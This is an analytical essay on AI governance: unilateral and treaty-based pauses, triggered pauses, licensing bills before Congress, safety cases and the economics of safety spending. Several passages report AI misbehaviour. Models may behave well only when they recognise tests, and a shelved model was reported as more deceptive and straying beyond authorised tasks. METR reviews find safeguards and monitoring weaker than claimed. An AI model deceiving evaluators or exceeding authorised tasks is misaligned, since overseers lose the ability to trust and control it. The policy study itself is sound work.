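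The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on. The old policy's escape clause covered cases where a rival had already passed a threshold or was about to, so that Anthropic would add only a little risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic may pass the threshold first. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka nevertheless thinks the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right, but he wants the company to answer for having made the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, says he never believed the promise.

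One company's halt does the most good if it persuades others to halt, and they are less likely to trust and follow a company that has already withdrawn a promise to halt because of competitive pressure.

The argument came up again in autumn 2026 under the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, coined the term for a view he opposes, that safety-minded companies, their employees and even whole countries should stop regardless of what others do. As Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, survival depends on the most careful companies being ahead when AI becomes really dangerous, so that they can pause then, use their lead to work on alignment and release a safe system just before the reckless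 ones catch up. If the careful companies stop now, they lose that chance. Mowshowitz accepts that much of humanity's chance may lie in worlds without a global pause, but he thinks resignations and public warnings help in those worlds too.

Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), objects that anyone can reason like this. He compares the plan with plain American jingoism. The tone is different, but in both cases people conclude that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good ones, and that they should therefore build it first. If every developer thinks so, they all race and nobody has much of a lead to use. "We are the careful ones" is therefore a weak reason for going on, because a company would believe it whether or not it was true, though this doesn't show that a company lowers the risk by stopping. Alexander replied that he does favour bargaining first. In a passage quoted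 in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

Geoffrey Irving of Resolution thinks the whole dispute concerns a bad version of the unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a leading company stops its frontier training on terms it defines itself, moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of sacking them, invites others to join, and resumes training if they don't. Some people would rather companies promised to pause if their rivals do. Irving doubts that this is easier to get, since each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others are doing, which companies rarely do.

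A pause that ends if nobody follows carries a limited risk. If an industry-wide pause would remove four percentage points of risk, and a failed attempt would add half a point by letting a careless rival get ahead (both numbers are invented), the attempt is worth making when the chance that the others follow is better than one in nine. A longer attempt would presumably persuade more people, but a company with a month's lead would lose it if it paused for long.

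### If one country stops

A government can stop all its companies at once, which removes the problem of domestic rivals but not foreign ones. In the American debate, the foreign rival is China. Anthropic argues, in a paper on what the rivalry might look like in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task is not to squander it.

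Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, and they could also steal American algorithms and model files. With less to copy, they would advance more slowly, though they would still make progress through their own research. So some of the risk would move abroad, but less of it, and later, than if the slowdown did not affect China.

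They think Washington could impose a temporary pause today with hardly any preparation. The simplest rule would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. They regard this as a stopgap until a gentler rule is ready. One such rule would reserve 70% of computing power for customers, on top of the 25% for safety. Another would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, three to four times Amodei's waiting period.

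Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways of holding China back. He supports three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass for that purpose, including one on chip security. This argument would justify the United States pausing alone for about the length of its lead, plus whatever delay the pause itself causes in China. That is shorter than the many years Lifland considers necessary, and Lifland says himself that the American lead is nowhere near that long.

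Part of the fear of China is that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI safely and use it to dominate other countries. That has little to do with catastrophe in the sense used here, because people would still control the future, though not the people most Americans would choose. It is still a drawback of a pause, and someone who cares a great deal about it can reasonably reject a one-country pause even if the pause lowers the risk of extinction. Such a pause would move the risk of catastrophe elsewhere only to the extent that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones or the race gets closer.

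### An international agreement

People who want a pause usually respond to all this by proposing a treaty. Lifland, setting out the AI Futures Project's plan, says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems set on racing regardless. In that case, it should go as slowly as it can without losing, while doing what it can to slow China down.

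His group's model for the agreement is Plan A, the slow and verified transition that Kokotajlo backs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, has drafted a stricter treaty, known as Plan S. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, bans research leading towards superintelligence and tracks AI chips to check compliance. Larsen and Dean name both plans as regimes that could follow their one-year delay.

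Amodei disagrees, and in the November sequel he calls pausing or stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first argument is a good one against stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a verifiable agreement that the authoritarian states have joined. The other two still apply, but someone who accepts the ten percent judgment doubts that people can build AI safely. Amodei does want the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

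Many people who build AI want an agreement to be possible before deciding whether to have one. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,386 signatures by September. The signers include Amodei, Pachocki, and senior scientists at Google DeepMind and Meta. They say that the world may need the option to buy time and that companies and countries under competitive pressure can't safely slow down alone, but they don't ask for a pause. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, commented that the effort works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. A person can support the effort without deciding whether a pause would lower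 the risk, because developing the tools is a small step compared with a pause and would make one less likely to fail.

The most important tool is a way to detect cheating. Larsen and Dean observe that any real slowdown either takes away something developers need, such as computing power, or makes them use it less efficiently. A company can evade either kind of rule by doing the forbidden work on some of its chips and misreporting how those chips are used. They propose that each company log every job on its chips, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. They admit that the two categories are hard to separate. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

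Auditors and evaluators can check only the chips they know about, so a treaty also needs a record of who owns the chips to help detect secret data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A few researchers looking for a better algorithm are much easier to hide, and better algorithms let people do more with the same chips, which is presumably why the stricter treaty bans some research outright. Enforcement has to be good enough that no government expects to lose the race by complying, but it doesn't have to be perfect, because the pause still gains time for everyone else if a cheat can work only slowly and on a small scale.

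The two governments have agreed on little so far. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence as well as the channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of that in the written statements. None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI or lets it inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel could still matter, because the two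 sides would need a shared account of what went wrong before agreeing on anything stronger.

### If a danger sign triggers the pause

Some people would rather keep developing AI until something goes wrong, or nearly does, and stop then. The attraction is that nobody gives up benefits until the danger is plain, and researchers get their extra time when they have the most relevant systems to study. Anthropic's old policy took this approach, as does the plan Alexander defends, in which the careful companies stop at the last safe moment.

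Anthropic's experience with biological weapons shows how hard it is to recognise when a pause is needed. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company introduced stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It was not willing to pause on the same sort of evidence. A pause would have cost far more, and no rival would have found the evidence persuasive.

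The difficulty is greater with loss of control, because the first unmistakable sign might be the catastrophe itself. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was about as clear a warning as anyone could have hoped for while the damage was still small. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to them. He responded by calling for pacing, and the industry did not stop. No company had said beforehand that such an incident would make it stop, so everyone could decide afterwards what it meant.

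Someone who favours a triggered pause therefore needs to specify in advance what sign would trigger it, who decides whether that sign has appeared, and what happens in doubtful cases. The rule for doubtful cases matters most because the evidence is so often ambiguous. If development continues when there is doubt, the pause will probably never start, but if doubt is enough to stop development, the pause may start almost at once, which is hardly different from pausing now. A company that would lose its lead by admitting that a threshold has been passed shouldn't decide whether it has, which is a reason to give outside assessors the job.

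A pause triggered by a warning sign still depends on the other premises. When the sign appears in one company's laboratory, its rivals may be weeks behind and have seen nothing alarming themselves. A government or a treaty could require them all to pause at the same sign, but that would have to be negotiated beforehand, while there is still time.

### How a pause ends

Most people who want a pause want AI development to resume eventually, and some of the strongest objections concern what happens then.

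During a pause, chip makers may keep producing chips and researchers may keep having ideas. If the stock of computing power doubled every year, developers would have four times as much after a two-year pause as before it. They might then take several steps in capability at once, without the chance to study the systems in between. In terms of the earlier example, the pause would have postponed the risk of each step, and those risks would then arrive together. One answer is to restrict chip production too. Another is to let developers resume gradually, for instance by raising the share of computing power they may use for research by a few percentage points at a time. Both answers require participants to keep to the agreement while the pause is ending, when each is tempted to go first.

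The opposite fear is that development would never resume. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), argues that AI now advances mainly because investors keep putting in more money, and that they are easily scared off. A pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress, after which AI would advance only through slow improvements in computer chips. The writer considers a future without superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, since everyone now alive would die anyway.

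Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers discussed earlier, finds it hard to understand the fear that a pause would never end. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace 2026) compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case she can never get warm again. Grace argues that people won't forget about advanced AI if it is as good as its supporters say. It seems right that a pause wouldn't last forever, but Grace may be too confident that it wouldn't last decades. Some countries built hardly any new nuclear reactors for a generation, even though nobody had forgotten how useful nuclear power was. A delay of that length would be a large loss, but only a permanent halt would be comparable to a catastrophe. If a permanent halt would be just as bad as a catastrophe, a pause that lowers the risk by four percentage points breaks even at a 4% chance of never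 ending. If it would be half as bad, the break-even chance is 8%.

The fear of a sudden jump and the fear of an AI winter can't both be fully justified. A jump needs eager investors and a large stock of unused chips, which nobody will have been buying if the money has gone. Which of the two is more likely depends a good deal on what companies are allowed to do during the pause. Under the cap that Larsen and Dean propose, the computing power taken from research would mostly go to customers. In one of their illustrations, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so companies could keep earning money from their existing models and investors would have some reason to stay. But the chips would still be running and connected, and a company that broke the agreement could turn them back to research very quickly. A treaty that shut down or dismantled the chips would be much harder to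 break suddenly, but it would also hurt investors much more.

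## Licensing and approval before training or release

Licensing tries to stop only dangerous models, whereas a pause stops safe ones too. The developer must prove that a model is safe, so doubt about the model counts against it. Someone who finds a ten percent risk unacceptable but doesn't want to give up AI's benefits to medicine can therefore favour licensing, provided that the test can tell dangerous models from safe ones and is done before a model becomes dangerous.

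### How a licence works

A licensing law first has to define which models it covers. Many proposals use the amount of training computation, which a developer knows in advance. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its heaviest duties fell on companies with revenues above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Quartz (2026) reports that a framework Anthropic published in June would start at 10^25 operations and apply to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

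Any such figure goes out of date as algorithms improve. A regulator would therefore want to lower the threshold over time, but the July summary mentions only a power to raise it.

The developer then files its evidence. Anthropic's framework (2026) would have developers test for a fixed list of dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and show how they have dealt with each. A fuller version is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues say a developer could argue that the model isn't able to cause a catastrophe, that the company's controls would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. The argument from inability gets weaker as the model improves.

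Somebody has to judge the evidence, and the law has to specify what happens if they don't finish in time. OpenAI has proposed a compulsory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release it once the deadline had passed. A shortage of staff at CAISI therefore wouldn't hold up a release beyond the deadline. If developers needed a licence before release, a shortage would keep their models off the market, which would give them a reason to lobby for more inspectors.

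A refusal can stop a model's release, its use inside the company, or further training. The developer can normally fix the fault and apply again. In June 2026, Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. Because some faults appear only after release, he wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block one. This works for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one whose files the public has already downloaded, because nobody can recall those copies.

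### Approval at release may come too late

By the time a developer asks for permission to release a model, it has trained the model and probably used it in its own research. Thieves may have stolen the model, and AI agents with access to the company's code and chips have had the chance to misuse them. Outsiders can examine internal use, at least when companies let them in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a pilot assessment of the danger from agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

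Approval before training would come ahead of these dangers, but the regulator would have no model to test. It would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models. As a rough approximation,

risk reduction ≈ *R* × *J* × *A* × *D*

where *R* is the risk on current terms, *J* is the share of it that comes from developers under the regulator's authority, *A* is the share that still lies ahead when the regulator decides, and *D* is the share of that danger which the regulator detects and the developer then removes. Suppose the risk is 10% and the regulator has authority over the developers responsible for 80% of it. The figures in the table are also invented.

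| Approval needed before | Danger still ahead (*A*) | Detected and removed (*D*) | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 30% | 2.2 points |
| Internal use | 80% | 50% | 3.2 points |
| Release | 40% | 50% | 1.6 points |

Approval before internal use does best here because the regulator can assess an existing model while most of the danger is still to come. If a regulator could detect half the danger from plans alone, approval before training would do better. A law can also require approval at more than one stage, which makes sense if each assessment detects dangers the others miss.

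### Dividing a total limit among models

A tolerability limit would apply to the total risk from AI, whereas a regulator licenses one model at a time. Suppose society will bear a total risk of 1%, and the regulator expects to license twenty models before the danger has passed. If each may add the same risk *x*, and the risks are independent, then

(1 − *x*)^20 = 0.99

so *x* is about 0.05%. If the same twenty models would carry a 10% risk without licensing, they contribute about 0.53% each. The regulator would have to distinguish a model with a one in 190 chance of causing a catastrophe from a model with a one in 2,000 chance.

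Equal shares are a simplification. Most of the danger probably comes from the most capable models, so the regulator might allow fifteen early models 0.02% each and keep 0.14% for each of the last five, which also comes to about 1%. The number of models matters too. If the regulator applied the 0.05% test to 200 models instead of twenty, the total would reach 9.5%, which is almost the risk that people called unacceptable in the first place. (If all the models shared one hidden flaw, their risks would overlap and the total would be smaller, but a regulator could hardly count on that.)

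The difference between one model's risk and the total risk also explains how someone can find today's models safe enough and still be alarmed about AI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models of summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Less than a year afterwards, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who had reviewed the report internally, put the risk from AI over the next decade above 10%. These estimates are compatible because most of the decade's models don't exist yet.

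### Whether anyone can measure 0.05%

The limit requires a lot of testing. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes around 6,000 trials without a failure. Testers can't stage 6,000 opportunities for a real catastrophe, so they measure smaller failures, such as a model disobeying instructions in a simulated office, and use them to estimate the risk of large ones. A model that can recognise tests may also behave well only during them.

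Aviation regulators enforce stricter limits. American guidance allows a fault that would destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer flies a new aircraft for that long before approval, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate the risk to the whole aircraft. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

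In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider a numerical limit on risk more principled than a limit on capability, but harder to check reliably. For now, they recommend that companies use risk limits to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. This gives a regulator something to measure, but it is still a matter of judgment whether a model with a given capability carries a 0.05% or a 0.5% risk.

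METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest how uncertain such judgments are. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, though it wanted more analysis in places. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's best guess in its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought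 the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Based on that review, a licensing body would give Anthropic a licence if the standard were a best guess that the risk is low, but not if the company had to show with confidence that the risk was below 0.05%. People who support licensing may therefore still disagree about almost everything a licence would do.

A safety test that cannot show that a risk is very small can still catch a bad model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released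 a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

So a leading company can hold back a model that fails its own tests and survive the delay. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what a failure meant, and a company under more financial pressure might have decided differently. OpenAI had already trained the model, so shelving it did nothing about the risks of training.

### The bills before Congress

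By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three measures that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The table also covers Amodei's aviation-style proposal and a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Its FRONTIER Act entry is based on the July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

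| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could stop | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a government licence | Development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Release | The model lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
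| Amodei's proposal | Technical testers and auditors | Release, including after the event | The model fails high safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Independent evaluators, whom developers may pay | Release or use | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, because it would keep a model off the market until the government approves it. Hashim and colleagues write that the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

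The July version of the FRONTIER Act left the burden of proof with the government. If a developer challenged an emergency order, the Commerce Secretary had to justify it, and even a final order lapsed after 90 days without a new finding. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) set a low threshold for catastrophic harm, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the danger also had to be imminent, which is a much harder test to meet. A 0.5% chance of ending humanity is ten times the 0.05% limit and implies an expected 40 million deaths, but an official might struggle to prove that a model with that risk posed a danger that was "present or impending".

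Trahan's July bill also asked verifiers to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test uses the comparative reading of "unacceptable" and sets no upper limit on the risk. A verifier who believed Bostrom's simplest calculation could approve a model with a 90% chance of killing everyone. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

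They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before both internal use and release, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the government could stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect after 18 months. Celeste Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three.

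In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and adds that liability alone isn't enough.

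Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, is more cautious about regulation than its chief executive's essays. It would override some state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to block or deter models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, but the draft requires an imminent risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June.

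### Braking near the cliff

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project opposes relying on safety cases to set the pace of AI. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work less well than expected.

He asks readers to imagine a magic box that accurately predicts whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. He argues that blocking only the models that fail this test would still be a mistake, because a spy could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, before its release. Companies might also keep their best models to themselves to avoid the test, leaving the public with a false sense of security. A promise to stop when things get dangerous is hard to believe, whereas slowing down now shows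 that a company is serious. A sudden halt later might also leave no time to negotiate with other countries.

A broader licence answers some of this. The regulator could approve only models that are secured against theft, and could require approval before internal use, so that developers couldn't avoid the test by keeping a model private. The point about negotiation is harder to answer. Other governments will have little reason to trust a licensing system until it has refused a valuable model, and by then it may be late to start talks.

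Westover's other main argument is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors will therefore rely on unprincipled judgments, and they will probably approve models they should refuse because they will be under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval. He adds that vague standards make favouritism easier.

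The natural reply is that the regulator should refuse a licence if nobody can make a compelling case. Licensing with a strict burden of proof would then stop every model above some level of capability. Westover expects that officials wouldn't enforce that burden. The dispute is therefore mostly about how regulators would behave when the evidence is unclear and the applicant is rich. METR's October review somewhat supports him, because it shows how a sincere reviewer can find the evidence inadequate and still rate the risk "low".

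Westover would begin with rules that require less judgment, such as a six-month wait before new models can help with AI research or a cap on the computing power used for that research, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. An inspector can check a date or count chips without deciding whether a model is trustworthy. These rules can replace licensing only temporarily, because someone eventually has to decide when it is safe to relax them.

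### Who pays the inspectors

Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate. Dave Karpf (2026) makes this argument about Amodei's embedded evaluators in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, which failed to stop the energy company's accounting fraud. Amodei likens the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have government authority behind them.

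Karpf's argument is strongest against voluntary schemes, so it is partly an argument for licensing. It also bears on the bills that rely on private verifiers. The July FRONTIER Act required each of the largest developers to retain its own verifier. It tried to limit the conflict of interest by having the government license the verifiers and a congressional watchdog report on their independence every year. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier companies, which is few enough for the government to assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, wouldn't depend on the company for their salaries. They would still earn much less than the company's staff, so Congress might need to pay them unusually well and restrict where they can work afterwards.

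Regulatory capture can start before a regulator exists, when companies help write the law. Anthropic's draft bill could be an example, but companies also know things about their models that legislators need to hear. Legislators can use that knowledge without letting companies choose the standard for refusing approval.

### One country's licence

An American licence can bind American developers and foreign companies that sell in the United States. It can't stop a laboratory in China from training a model for domestic use or publishing one that anybody can download. In the formula above, these developers lower *J*, the share of the risk under the regulator's authority. Westover also lists, among the smaller problems with safety cases, that a refusal that lasted too long might let an adversary build powerful AI first.

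A country loses less of its lead under licensing than under a national pause, because models that pass review can still be trained or released. Refusing a licence also slows foreign rivals a little, since it leaves them less to copy. If the risk from foreign models is large, though, each country needs a reason to trust the others' licences. Countries accept one another's aircraft certificates because they share standards and can inspect the evidence. Doing the same for AI would mean showing a rival power at least part of how their best models work, and neither the United States nor China seems close to doing that.

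### Licensing compared with a pause

Officials enforcing a pause need to find out whether anybody is training a more capable model. Under a licensing system, they also need to know how dangerous each model is and be willing to refuse one that may be worth billions to its developer. Supporters of licensing therefore have to believe that tests will improve or that regulators will treat weak tests as a reason to refuse a license.

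People can support licensing without agreeing that every more capable model is too dangerous, or that the risk of catastrophe is ten percent. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% can back the same test, though the first will expect most models to pass and the second will expect most to fail. Nobody has to decide in advance how long development should stop, because the restriction on each model ends when its developer satisfies the regulator. A developer that is refused a license also has a strong commercial reason to work on the fault the regulator found, whereas a company in a general pause might use the time to serve more customers.

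Licensing loses most of these advantages if no model can pass. A regulator who enforces the burden of proof will then refuse every application above a certain level of capability. The country will have a pause that its legislature never voted for, with no treaty to hold back rivals and no plan for using the time. Legislators should decide beforehand whether they would accept such a pause. If officials suspect that legislators wouldn't, they will probably lower the standard until a model passes.

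## Larger investment in safety

Spending more on safety requires fewer extra assumptions than the other policies people derive from judging a ten percent risk unacceptable. A company can hire more alignment researchers whether or not its rivals do, and a government can fund them without deciding which models are dangerous or when a halt in development should end. The spending is small compared with what the industry spends on chips, so a programme that achieves nothing does little harm.

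The two remaining premises are that spending money or computing power on safety reduces the risk, and that the work doesn't speed up AI capabilities so much that the lost time outweighs what researchers learn.

### Putting a price on the risk

The economist Charles Jones, who earlier studied how much risk to accept for faster growth, examines spending on safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He takes AI development as given and counts only the interests of people now alive. His benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

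American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. This figure, the value of a statistical life, reflects what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same arithmetic, a person should pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% chance of dying, and $1 million to avoid a 10% chance.

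The method works less well for the last figure, because hardly anyone can pay twelve years' income. Jones partly addresses this by assuming that each further sacrifice hurts more, so that losing a dollar hurts a person four times as much once she has given up half her consumption.

In his model, people spend a share *s* of their income on safety for a period of about ten years, and the catastrophe either happens at the end of it or never does. The best share satisfies

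*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *δ* is the risk of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by her yearly consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v*, which multiply to 1.8%. If *η* is zero, so is the best share, however high the risk.

His full calculation assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. At a 1% risk, his answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

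This March 2025 version of the calculation appears to contain an error. It seems to include ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of lost consumption. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' income. The model values a life at about 122 years' income after allowing for ageing and discounting, so reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.4 years' income, about a quarter of the cost. If people bear the cost in all ten years, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero, which weakens the main result that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

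At a 10% risk, the tenfold higher danger exactly offsets the tenfold higher cost, so 15.8% is the right answer. The table shows how the result at 10% depends on effectiveness, which Jones measures as the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove.

| Effectiveness | Best yearly spending, one year's cost counted | Best yearly spending, ten years' cost counted | Risk left in the second case |
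|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% of GDP | 12.5% of GDP | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 52% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| 1% | Nothing | Nothing | 10% |

When the full cost is counted, optimal spending is zero if effectiveness is below about 15%. It is also lower at 80% effectiveness than at 50%, because very effective work achieves its aim sooner. Concern for later generations justifies spending more, and counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

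The zero in the bottom row understates the case for a modest programme, because the model makes the first billion dollars barely more productive than the hundredth billion, whereas real funders can start with the best projects. A better test is to value the lives of the 340 million people in the United States at $10 million each, which gives $3.4 quadrillion. A billion dollars is then worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.00003 percentage points, even without counting lives in other countries.

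### What developers spend now

The best recent figures come from Anthropic. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports the company's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, based on best-effort labels. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing in the second quarter, and paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of the year. If research took the other 73%, safety received about $240 million a quarter, or roughly a billion dollars a year, before salaries. The true figure may be lower, because some of that 73% served free users.

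Ten developers spending a billion dollars each would spend about 0.03% of American GDP. The 15.8% in the table would be $4.6 trillion a year, too much to spend sensibly because there aren't enough researchers or chips. Growiec and Prettner reach a similarly large figure. Their planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove a risk of just 1%. If safety work is at all effective, present spending is too low, but these figures don't show by how much.

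In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years, but it dissolved the team responsible within a year. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Companies have a reason to spend less on safety than the public would want, because each developer pays for its own safety work while everyone benefits. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. Such a tax would not rely on companies' goodwill, and by making chips more expensive it might also slow progress in capabilities a little.

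### Customers or capability research

More computing power for safety leaves less for other uses. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, the work of making models more powerful.

Gan imagines a developer that needs 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers. Each month adds some risk, as does each step in capability, and safety knowledge reduces both. Because returns diminish, doubling the safety share speeds up the growth of safety knowledge by only about a fifth. A regulator then looks for the split that lowers the risk most while customers lose no more than about two months' worth of service.

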